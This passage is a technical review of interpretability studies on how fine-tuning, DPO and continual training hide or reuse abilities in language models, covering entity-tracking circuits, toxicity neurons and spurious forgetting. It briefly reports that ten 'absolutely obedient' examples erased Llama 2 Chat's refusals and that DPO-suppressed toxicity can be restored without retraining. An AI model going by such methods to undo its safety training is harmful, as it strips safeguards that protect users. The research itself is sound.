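Researchers cannot choose the original abilities of an existing language model, but they can sometimes work out how it performs a simple task. They look for a circuit, a small set of components that can do the task mostly without the rest of the model. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for such a circuit for entity tracking in Meta's Llama-7B. In this task, the prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F"), and the model has to identify what one of them contains.

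Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads. Some heads compute the position of the right object in the list, others pass this position on, and a last group fetches the object at that position. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every other head with its average, which removes any information about the particular boxes. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama.

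| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The old circuit accounts for 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random circuits of the same size score almost zero. Goat's and FLoat's own circuits are larger, with 175 heads each. They include most of the original 72 heads, and the new heads perform the same functions as the old ones.

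Prakash and colleagues then patched activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama. Llama matched the fine-tuned models when it received the outputs of their object-fetching heads. Those outputs already contain the answer, so this mainly shows that Llama can use it. Patching the heads that pass on the position is more informative, because Llama still has to fetch the object, and this also raised its accuracy well above normal. Fine-tuning had therefore improved a computation that Llama and the fine-tuned models still shared. However, none of these models had lost the ability to track entities, so the study supports the idea that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms but does not test whether the mechanism for a behaviour remains after the behaviour is lost.

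Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, made a behaviour disappear by fine-tuning GPT-2 small. The original model can complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom reached the station, Anna handed a ticket to" with "Tom". In the known circuit for this task, some attention heads detect that "Anna" occurs twice and steer attention away from that name, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name. The model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one was 3.55 before fine-tuning and −11.06 after five passes through sentences altered to end in the repeated name.

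Retraining on correct sentences restored the behaviour within a few passes, and the original heads resumed their earlier functions. The recovery could reflect new learning rather than survival, because the correct sentences also teach the task. In an undamaged model, three passes through them raised the score from 3.55 to 11.56. The return of the same heads is some evidence that part of the circuit had survived, though they may just be the easiest place to build it.

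In another experiment, which is closer to a bypass, Chhabra and colleagues trained the model on sentences whose final name had been replaced with a random one that appeared nowhere else in the sentence. Afterward, the name movers no longer copied the right name. The researchers traced the problem to the heads before them, which now directed attention away from both names. The name movers may still be able to copy. Restoring their original attention patterns inside the corrupted model would test this.

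Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that earlier studies chose tasks the models already did well. They fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on maths tasks where the original accuracy was low. The circuits kept similar components, but the connections between components changed two to three times as much as the components did. This suggests fine-tuning does more than strengthen an existing circuit when the model starts out poor at the task. The comparison somewhat overstates the rewiring, because a component stays in the circuit if it keeps one important connection, even if all its others change.

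### One shared circuit or two separate ones

How a model first learns related abilities may affect whether fine-tuning can suppress one without affecting the others. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) studied this in two-layer transformers. Each model saw four short strings, all followed by their first token or all by their last, and had to apply the same rule to a fifth string. In the balanced condition, the two rules were equally common throughout pretraining. In the imbalanced condition, copying the last token made up 90% of the examples at first and fell gradually to 50%.

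All 100 models in the imbalanced condition learned both rules well enough to use them on new strings, but only 22 of the 100 balanced models did. Bruijns and colleagues then trained the successful models to refuse one rule while still following the other. The balanced models often refused the wrong rule, especially early in the refusal training, while the imbalanced models rarely did.

The reason seems to be how the models were organised before that training began. When the researchers replaced the output of the second layer's attention with its average, accuracy in the balanced models fell to 52% for copying the first token and 43% for copying the last. In the imbalanced models, it fell to 2% for the first token but stayed at 99% for the last, because copying the last token depended mainly on the feed-forward part of that layer. Activation patching pointed to the same division between attention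 and the feed-forward part.

After refusal training, patching the components that had done the copying could trigger a refusal. So training had built the refusals into the components that perform the tasks, rather than just changing the output. If two tasks share those components, a change meant for one can easily affect the other. This complicates the idea that a wrapper can be added to a single ability and later removed.

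In a second experiment, models learned sentences about fictional people, some of which broke rules such as "Bob is a builder". The share of rule-breaking sentences started low and grew over time in the imbalanced condition, and stayed constant in the balanced one. Fine-tuning on correct sentences then reduced violations in freely written text to almost zero in both conditions. But when a prompt directly tested a rule, the balanced models gave more probability to answers that broke it than the imbalanced models did, so they had kept a tendency that ordinary samples of their writing would not have revealed. Bruijns and colleagues say it is unclear how far either result extends to larger models, which learn many tasks at once.

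### How far the small models generalise

The artificial tasks prove that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it, and they show which tests can detect this. They do not measure how often fine-tuning hides abilities in practice. Jain and colleagues designed their data so that adding one to an old answer would solve the new task. Refusal may be similar, if a model works out an answer and a small later change blocks it, but few things that developers teach a model are as simple as adding one. Some large models also go through much longer and more varied fine-tuning than these small ones did.

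*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) runs a larger-scale version of the retraining test. Qwen3.5-9B, a dense model, could already solve about 95% of a set of competition maths problems. Sheikh trained a LoRA adapter on 579 of the model's own correct solutions, about eight times each, and then on everyday instructions. After 20 updates on the instructions, accuracy had fallen to 59%, even when Sheikh made the model begin by reasoning. A version trained on 4,480 solutions once each stayed at 95%.

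Five updates on new maths solutions closed 98% of the gap between the two versions. That result alone might reflect fast relearning. But 20 updates on reasoning examples with almost no maths closed just as much of the gap, and those examples could hardly have taught the model to solve competition problems. Prompting the model with "Wait" whenever it stopped too early recovered only 41% of the loss.

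The result was different for a skill the original model lacked. Sheikh taught the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, and the same 20 updates on everyday instructions wiped out the skill, no matter how often the model had seen each solution. This is consistent with the idea that abilities from pretraining are harder to remove than those from fine-tuning, but the evidence comes from a single task.

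Other evidence from real models is less consistent with the idea that fine-tuning adds a small, local wrapper. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on medicine drastically reduced its accuracy in mathematical reasoning. In 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task tested, performance on at least one other benchmark collapsed. The weight changes consisted of a few strong components that carried the new task and a broad background resembling random noise, which the paper says caused much of the harm to other abilities. Deleting a dozen neurons would not undo such a widespread change, even if much of the old ability remained.

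## Toxic output after preference training in GPT-2

The best-known account of a dense language model bypassing an ability concerns toxic text, such as insults and obscenities. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, to write less of it. They concluded that the model had kept the ability to write toxic text but learned to bypass it. Later work, some of it co-authored by Lee, supports the claim that the ability remains but disputes much of the claim about the bypass.

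### Training on preferred and rejected text

Lee and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training a model on people's preferences. DPO learns from pairs of continuations of the same prompt x, a preferred one y₊ and a rejected one y₋. For each pair, the loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x))])

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, σ is the sigmoid function and β is a scaling constant. The loss falls when the preferred text gains probability relative to the rejected text. Before training, the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of y₊ and halves that of y₋, the loss falls to about 0.63. Like the unlearning loss, the formula doesn't specify which weights should change.

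The researchers made 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences to train GPT-2 with direct preference optimization (DPO). The preferred text in each pair was GPT-2's ordinary continuation. The rejected text was a continuation written while a toxicity classifier was used to push the model's activations towards toxic words. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out extremely toxic text, DPO lowered the average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208, as scored by an automated tool on a scale from 0 to 1. Given the prompt "Holy", the original model continued with a swear word and the trained one with "cow". Training made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

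### Neurons that promote toxic words

The model has a vector e for every word in its vocabulary. If a neuron with output vector v and activation m adds mv to the residual stream, then, leaving aside later layers, it multiplies a word's unnormalised probability by

exp(m e · v)

If e · v is 2 and the activation is 0.5, the factor is about 2.7. A neuron therefore promotes the words whose vectors point the same way as its output.

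To find the neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The probe read the average residual stream in the last layer and classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. It also gave the researchers a direction for toxicity, which they compared with the output vectors of all 98,304 feed-forward neurons. They picked the 128 closest matches. Several of these promote swear words, while one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". (The same probe had guided the rejected text in the training pairs, so it would be surprising if DPO had not moved the model along this direction.)

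They then subtracted some of these vectors from the last layer's residual stream while the original GPT-2 generated text. Subtracting the output vector of the most toxic neuron, which is in layer 19, lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's direction instead lowered it to 0.245. These directions clearly affect the model's output, but the subtraction applies to every token, whether or not the neuron is active, so it does not show how much of the toxicity comes from the neuron itself.

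*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports a more direct test on a multilingual model, mGPT. Lowering the activations of 36 toxic neurons reduced average toxicity across 17 languages. This intervention may still do more than turn the neurons off, because a neuron with a negative activation outputs the opposite of its usual vector.

### An offset that keeps toxic neurons quiet

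DPO hardly changed the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues compared the weights before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity was above 0.99 throughout the model, including for the toxic neurons' patterns and output vectors. The average size of the change was below 0.00001 everywhere except in the final layer, which turns activations into words.

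Yet the leading toxic neurons were less active on the test prompts. A neuron with pattern k is active on an input x if

φ(k · x) > 0

GPT-2's φ is the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. It is positive whenever k · x is positive, leaving aside the threshold term. If training changes the input from x to x + δ, an active neuron switches off when

k · δ ≤ −k · x

The offset δ must push against the neuron's pattern at least as hard as the old input pushed along it.

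Lee and colleagues measured δ just before the feed-forward part of layer 19. The shift was similar from prompt to prompt, and it moved many inputs out of the region that activates the most toxic neuron. To find the source of the shift, they looked at how DPO had changed the output vectors of neurons in earlier layers. Surprisingly, most had changed in the opposite direction to δ.

A GELU neuron has a slightly negative activation when it is "off". If its activation is −0.1 and DPO changes its output vector by −0.01 along the direction of δ, the product is +0.001, a tiny shift towards δ. The 19 layers before layer 19 contain 77,824 neurons, so many such shifts can add up to a substantial offset while every weight stays almost the same. Lee and colleagues suggest that the weight changes are so small because DPO penalises departures from the original model. They contrast these small, widespread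 changes with the more localised wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in late layers after ordinary fine-tuning.

Lee and colleagues could reverse the drop in toxicity without retraining, completely in GPT-2 and partly in Llama 2 7B. This is better evidence that the ability to produce toxic text survived than the small size of the weight changes, because those same changes removed more than half of the toxicity and could also have damaged the ability.

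The Llama results, which Lee and colleagues added in the conference version of the paper, also show that the offset is not universal. DPO lowered Llama's toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138 and again left the toxic neurons' weights nearly unchanged. But earlier layers did not show the pattern of changes that produced the offset in GPT-2. Llama's neurons have a different form, in which the activation is a product of two factors:

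m = φ(k · x)(w · x)

The first factor acts as a gate, and both factors were smaller after DPO. Since k and w had barely changed, the input x had presumably shifted here too, but the paper does not trace the source of that shift.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

A toxic neuron that becomes less active after DPO may still contribute little to the drop in toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) measured the contribution of such neurons by activation patching. They took four models from before DPO and set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by making these neurons less active, patching them should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did.

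| Model | Original toxicity | Toxic neurons patched | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

GPT-2's scores differ from those in the earlier study because Yang and colleagues used a different toxicity classifier. When they patched only the 3 to 59 neurons per model whose output vectors clearly promote toxic words, the share ranged from 0.4% to 19.7%.

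These neurons still have a large effect for their number. In GPT-2, 256 neurons make up 0.26% of the total but account for almost a quarter of DPO's effect. In Mistral, 256 neurons make up 0.06% and account for a sixth. Lee and colleagues had therefore found neurons with unusual influence on toxicity, but most of DPO's effect does not depend on suppressing them.

The share of the reduction that the toxic neurons explain depends heavily on the method. The first version of the reply, *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (November 2024), put it at 31.8%, and another version, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, put it at 4.9%. Both figures measure how much less the neurons write along the probe's direction and leave out their effects on later layers. All the estimates still leave most of the reduction unexplained.

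A separate group reached a similar result without DPO in *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Strengthening GPT-2's toxic neurons quickly made its text more toxic, but suppressing them lowered toxicity by less than 0.08. Suppressing more of them did not help, and toxicity sometimes rose again. This asymmetry is a reason for caution about reversal experiments, because strengthening a component may produce a behaviour that the model ordinarily produces mostly by other means.

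### Small shifts across most neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution to toxicity had changed:

Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ before DPO − mᵢvᵢ after DPO) · W / ‖W‖

W is the direction of a toxicity probe, so Δᵢ is positive if neuron i now writes less along that direction. Δᵢ was positive for only 52% to 58% of the neurons, depending on the model. The others now write more along it, which cancels most of the reduction from the first group.

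The neurons with a positive Δᵢ fall into four groups, based on whether each neuron's output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. The last four columns show the share of these neurons in each group.

| Output vector | Activation before DPO | Change in activation | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Down | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
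| Towards toxicity | Negative | Down | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Up | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Up | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

The neurons that Lee and colleagues studied belong in the first row. A negative activation reverses a neuron's vector, so a neuron in the last row adds a little toxicity until its activation moves closer to zero. This last group is so large in GPT-2 because 87% of the model's neurons have negative activations on average.

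Patching only the first group produced 41% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and 2% to 7% in the other models. Patching all four groups produced 85% to 121% of the effect. Patching all four can exceed DPO's own effect because it leaves out the neurons that DPO made more toxic. When Yang and colleagues patched only those neurons, GPT-2's toxicity rose from 0.545 to 0.853.

This is good evidence that the effect is widespread, but weaker evidence that the four groups are real parts of a mechanism. Two yes-or-no properties will sort any set of neurons into four groups, and Yang and colleagues chose the neurons because their contributions had moved in the right direction. Llama's nearly equal groups are about what random changes would produce. The correlation between a neuron's change in activation and its alignment with toxicity was at most 0.004 in every model, and they describe the changes as largely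 random. Running the same analysis after fine-tuning on something unrelated to toxicity would show how much of the pattern is specific to DPO.

Another of their experiments avoids this selection problem because it uses no information from the DPO-trained models. They took the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity probe and changed each activation by 1% in the direction expected to reduce toxicity. This made the original models no more toxic than the DPO versions, though their text matched real Wikipedia continuations somewhat less well on one measure. Many tiny changes can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does, but this does not prove that DPO works the same way.

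### One direction spread over many neurons

Several parts of the first account still hold. The toxic neurons keep their weights, they are less active after DPO, and in GPT-2 the residual stream shifts in a consistent direction. But the idea that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by steering the residual stream past those neurons has not held up.

The offset can also make toxic words less likely by shifting the output away from the toxicity direction, even if every toxic neuron stays as active as before. Lee and colleagues showed this in their subtraction test, where removing the probe's direction in the last layer gave 85% of the reduction that DPO achieved. On this reading, the offset does quiet the toxic neurons, but its direct effect on the output may matter more.

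In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) found a similar common shift in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on general preference data. For each prompt, they compared the change in the final hidden state with the average change over all prompts. Most of the cosine similarities were well above 0.9, so the changes were nearly parallel. A change can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be simple in their combined output.

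Raina and colleagues also argue that the mathematics of DPO leads to such a shift. For a choice between two next tokens, the difference in log-probability is

h · (e₊ − e₋)

where h is the final hidden state and e₊ and e₋ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. Training to widen this gap pushes h along e₊ − e₋. But different examples have different token pairs, and *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the formula alone therefore does not imply a common direction. For longer answers, it holds exactly only at the point where the two texts first diverge. The evidence for a common shift is thus the measurement, not the derivation.

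The effect may also be concentrated in certain layers. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) moved activations from a preference-trained version of Llama-3.2-1B into the original, one layer at a time. A few middle layers produced most of the change in preferences, while early and late layers contributed little. Yang and colleagues found the largest reductions in later layers, though their probe came from the last layer, which may have biased the result. The two studies also used different models and different kinds of preference. Because a single layer contains thousands of neurons, the effect could be concentrated in a few layers and still be spread over many neurons.

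To show that training bypassed a single pathway, researchers therefore need to find a component that promotes the old behaviour and is less active after training, then measure how much of the change in behaviour disappears when they undo the change in that component. Deleting the component is not a reliable way to remove the ability, since GPT-2 remained toxic when Duan and colleagues suppressed its most toxic neurons. A direction in the residual stream may be a better target than a list of neurons, and some researchers have proposed a common shift along such a direction to explain why models stop stating facts they have learned.

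Even a single direction may be too simple a description of toxicity. Yang and colleagues split GPT-2's toxicity into three directions, roughly for obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of the neurons' output vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one of these directions and away from it along another, so whether a neuron counts as toxic depends on the kind of toxicity.

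It is also unclear how well a model's internal representation of toxicity survives DPO. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used ordinary DPO to lower the share of toxic responses from Gemma-3-1B from 23% to 11%. They then tested whether probes could still tell toxic from non-toxic responses using the model's activations. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random toxic response a higher score than a random non-toxic one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes from before the training scored 0.866, and newly trained ones scored 0.770. Much of the information was still there, but apparently in a less accessible form. The results come from one noisy training run, and the new probes oddly did worse than the old ones. A successful probe would also show only that the model distinguishes toxic text from other text, which it might need to do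 to avoid writing it.

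## Facts that vanish during later training and return

Fine-tuning a language model on new facts often makes it worse at recalling old ones. Sometimes the old facts are still in the weights, a case researchers call spurious forgetting. It happens in dense models, which have no router to drift, and when no one has tried to remove the facts.

### Recall restored by practice on other questions

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They distinguish a model's underlying knowledge from its task alignment, which is its ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of task. To control which facts their model learned, they invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of these people, and then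 on questions and answers about people from the same group. Finally, they trained it on questions and answers about 20,000 people who were not in the earlier training data.

In the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. A copy from step 150 recovered to nearly 100%, and one from the end of training to 96%. Because the retraining half did not contain the answers to the test half, this is much stronger evidence that the facts survived than most retraining tests provide.

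Their experiment on safety training is less convincing. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that taught it to be an absolutely obedient assistant cut its safety score on harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals brought the score back to 99%. The refusals demonstrate the behaviour that had disappeared, so the model may have learned to refuse again.

Zheng and colleagues also found that during the first 150 steps of training on the new people, the weight changes lay in nearly the same space as those that had taught the model to answer the old questions, which suggests that training was undoing that earlier stage. Later changes went in very different directions, especially in the bottom layers. The researchers therefore froze the input embeddings and the bottom layers during the last stage. This raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and the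 model still learned almost all the new facts. Among other methods that used no old data and learned the new facts about as well, the best reached 23%.

Mixing 20% of the old questions into the training data gave 77%. Freezing therefore prevents only part of the loss, even though the recovery test shows that the model still had nearly all the facts.

### Old facts that return without practice

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that old facts can come back while a model trains only on new ones. They trained a small transformer with attention but no feed-forward layers on two sets of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as hometown, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for the people in A and the other for the people in B.

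They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people. In one run, the new people were set C, whose answers came from both halves. In another, the new people were set B′, whose answers came only from B's half.

With C, recall of both old sets declined slowly and steadily. With B′, recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A went through three phases:

- **Collapse:** it fell to 12% after about 50 steps, before the model had learned half of the new facts.
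- **Recovery:** it came partway back as the model learned the rest, although the training data contained nothing about A.
- **Erosion:** it then declined slowly, and stood at 29% after 1,200 steps.

A version of the transformer with feed-forward layers recovered more fully. Its recall of A fell to 53%, returned to 93% and later declined to 75%.

Even at the lowest point of the collapse, the attention-only model still ranked the right answer above every other answer from A's half for 86% of A's facts. It could still distinguish A's people from one another, but it ranked answers from the wrong half higher.

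### One shift for every old fact

Palit and colleagues explain this with a much smaller network that works as an associative memory. It stores each fact as a pair: a key, which represents the subject and the question, and a value, which is the answer. The key for fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is a unit vector that all keys share, eᵢ is a random unit vector specific to this fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In the transformer, keys overlap because questions about hometowns are worded similarly.

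The network multiplies the key by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden state h, normalises it to a fixed length, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to score the answers:

hᵢ = W₁kᵢ, xᵢ = √d hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖, scores = W₂xᵢ

where d is the number of entries in the hidden state. Now suppose the network trains on n new facts. Let δ_b be the error on new fact b, meaning the gradient of its loss with respect to its hidden state. A training step with learning rate η changes the first matrix by

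ΔW₁ = −(η/n) Σ_b δ_b k_bᵀ

An old fact a is not in the training data, but its hidden state also depends on W₁. Its key stays the same, so the hidden state moves by

Δhₐ = ΔW₁kₐ = −(η/n) Σ_b (k_b · kₐ) δ_b

Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so the fact-specific parts of two keys hardly overlap, and k_b · kₐ is close to α for every pair. This leaves

Δhₐ ≈ −ηα δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error on the new facts. The right-hand side does not depend on which old fact it is, so all the old hidden states move together.

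The average error is large only if the new facts have something in common. Before fine-tuning, the network spreads its guesses for unfamiliar keys over both halves of the answers. If all the new answers lie in B's half, every error includes a push towards that half, and these pushes add up. They largely cancel if the new answers come from both halves, as in C.

The shared push also acts much faster than the network learns individual facts. A new fact's own error affects its hidden state with weight 1/n, while the average error affects every state with weight α. In the small network, n is 128 and α is 0.5, so α is 64 times as large as 1/n.

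### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first indicates the half, and the second picks an answer within that half. The answers have the vectors Boston (−1, 1), Denver (−1, −1), Lagos (1, 1) and Oslo (1, −1), and each answer's score is the dot product of its vector with the normalised hidden state. People in A come from Boston or Denver. One person from Boston has the hidden state (−1, 1).

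The new people come from Lagos and Oslo in equal numbers, so their errors cancel in the second entry but not in the first. Suppose the average errors, multiplied by the learning rate, add up to (−6, 0) over the early steps. With α at 0.5, every old hidden state moves by −0.5 × (−6, 0) = (3, 0), and the Boston state becomes (2, 1).

| Stage | Hidden state | After normalisation | Boston | Denver | Lagos | Oslo |
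|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| After the shift | (2, 1) | (1.26, 0.63) | −0.63 | −1.90 | 1.90 | 0.63 |
| Shift subtracted | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The model now answers "Lagos", although Boston still scores higher than Denver. Subtracting (3, 0) restores the right answer. The same subtraction works for someone from Denver, for whom the model's state has moved from (−1, −1) to (2, −1) and its answer has become "Oslo". This one correction repairs every old fact, and it can be made without knowing the individual answers.

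Normalisation makes the shift more damaging because it fixes the vector's length, so a larger first entry shrinks the second. The gap between Boston and Denver falls from 2 to 1.26 after the shift, and would fall to 0.35 if the shift were (9, 0).

### How learning the new facts withdraws the shift

Normalisation also brings the old facts back. For example, suppose a new person from Lagos has the hidden state (2, −1) early in training, and the model wrongly scores Oslo 1.26 higher than Lagos. If the first entry grew to 8, this gap would shrink to 0.35, so a larger shift reduces the error by making the wrong fact-specific signal relatively smaller.

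Later, the model learns this person's hometown, and the state becomes (2, 1). Lagos now leads Oslo by 1.26, and raising the first entry to 8 would again shrink the gap to 0.35. This time a larger shift would weaken a correct signal, so training reduces the shift. Old and new keys share μ, so the old hidden states move back as well.

Palit and colleagues derive an approximate equation for the size s of the shift:

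ds/dt = α√d σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here σ is the size of the fact-specific part of a new hidden state. The margin γ_sh measures how strongly the shared direction favours the right answer over the model's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the fact-specific part. Early on, γ_sh is positive and γ_ind is negative, so the shift grows. Once the model prefers the correct half, γ_sh falls to about zero. When γ_ind becomes positive, the right-hand side turns negative and the shift shrinks.

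Without normalisation, the equation is ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term to reduce the shift. In simulations without normalisation, the old facts never returned.

In the small network with normalisation, recall of A fell to 17%. Palit and colleagues then removed the part of the change in W₁ that acts on μ and kept everything else, including the retrained second matrix. At the point where recall was lowest, this edit restored it to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the same edit raised recall from 55% to 91%.

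These results also expose a problem with a detector that Wang (2025) proposes in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*. The detector treats forgetting as real when a model's average hidden state on the old task has changed by more than a set amount. A common shift changes this average, so the detector could count facts as lost when the model still has them but can no longer reach them.

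### The slower loss of individual facts

Erosion comes from the small terms that the approximation left out. The fact-specific parts of an old key and a new key overlap slightly, so learning the new fact shifts the old hidden state slightly towards the new answer. These shifts differ from one old fact to the next, and nothing in the training reverses them. When the small network got a fact from A wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

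B loses facts mainly because training on the new facts keeps changing how the network reads out the answers they share with B. The common shift does little harm to B because it favours B's half.

The two processes need different remedies. When Palit and colleagues blocked changes along the shared direction throughout training, recall of A never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45%, slightly below the 51% reached with ordinary training. Replaying 16 of A's 128 facts in every batch raised recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50% at the bottom of the collapse, but only from 54% to 62% at the end of training.

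The grammar experiments by Luo and colleagues also had a fast and a slow stage, but the suppressed behaviour did not return by itself.

### Subtracting the shift in the transformer

A larger model may not work like this small network, so Palit and colleagues looked for the same shift in the transformer. For each attribute, they averaged the change in answer scores over all the people in A, then subtracted this average from every person's scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. The correction for a given attribute was the same for all 2,000 people, so it could not have supplied any individual's answer, which is very good evidence that the facts were still in the model.

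The shared shift causes only part of the collapse. When the researchers kept it and removed the fact-specific changes, recall fell less than it had in the trained model. The shift leaves the correct answers for many old facts barely ahead of competing answers, and the fact-specific changes then put them behind. Without the shift, those changes cause only a gradual decline in recall.

At the lowest point of the collapse, the researchers restored groups of weights to their original values to find where the shift came from. Restoring the attention weights that determine what each head writes removed 84% of the shift, while restoring those that determine which tokens it reads removed 11%. The old facts therefore go missing mainly because of a change in what the heads write, not in which tokens they read. In the version with feed-forward layers, those layers and the attention weights that determine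 what each head writes each accounted for about half of the shift.

The timing also fits the theory. Recall of A was lowest anywhere from step 34 to step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. This range applies only to training on 500 new people. With 125, the model had learned 89% of the new facts before recall of A began to improve.

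### Removing one direction from a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 old facts, 87% of which the model answered correctly at the start. In separate runs, they fine-tuned the model on new facts about invented people, with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages, and on new facts about real products whose manufacturers the model could not name. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old answer.

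Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, apparently because training made the model more likely to answer. It then fell in both runs. With invented people, recall partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, but with real products it kept falling even after the model had learned all of them.

Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to what the subjects reveal about their answers. A product's type suggests what kind of company makes it, whereas an invented person's name gives no clue to their employer. Because the shared direction keeps helping the model choose among manufacturers, training does not remove the shift. This explanation is plausible, but invented people and real products differ in other ways too. Shuffling the manufacturers among the same products would be a better test.

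The old facts appear in many kinds of prompt, so the researchers could not average over one set of hidden states and edited the weights instead. For each of 112 weight matrices, they computed the change since the start of fine-tuning. Like any matrix, this change is a sum of simple pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. They removed the largest piece.

| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Same, after the edit | New facts recalled | Same, after the edit |
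|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

After 80 training steps on invented people, the edit recovered 49 of the 59 points lost since the start. With real products, it restored many facts that training never brought back. Removing a random piece of the same size made no difference, but this is a weak control because a random direction is unlikely to affect any particular behaviour.

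The edit also moves each matrix part of the way back to its original weights, and going all the way back would trivially restore every old fact. The removed piece accounts for only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change, but removing it also lowers accuracy on the new facts. To check whether the edit only reverses part of the training, Palit and colleagues compared the edited model with an earlier checkpoint that knew equally many new facts. For real products, when both had 34% accuracy on new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the checkpoint 73%. At 66% accuracy, they recalled 79% and 72%. The edit therefore does more than reverse training, but at step 400, stopping earlier would have achieved 17 of its 24 points of improvement.

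In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) reduced forgetting in a similar way after LoRA training. They scaled down strong new directions that LoRA had introduced, which improved the model's predictions on pretraining text with little loss of performance on the new task. They almost never found such directions in fully fine-tuned models. Palit and colleagues may have found one because they decomposed the change in each matrix, where a direction can stand out even if it is small compared with the original weights.

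### When old facts do not collapse, or do not return

In the small network, the collapse slows as α gets smaller, until only gradual erosion remains. The collapse also happens only when the new answers are concentrated in a region that the old facts do not use. A low learning rate or a small number of new facts can make the collapse too shallow to notice. In the transformer with feed-forward layers, recall of A stayed above 90% when there were 125 or 250 new people instead of 500. Zheng and colleagues similarly saw little forgetting with 20 or 200 people per task, and more with 2,000.

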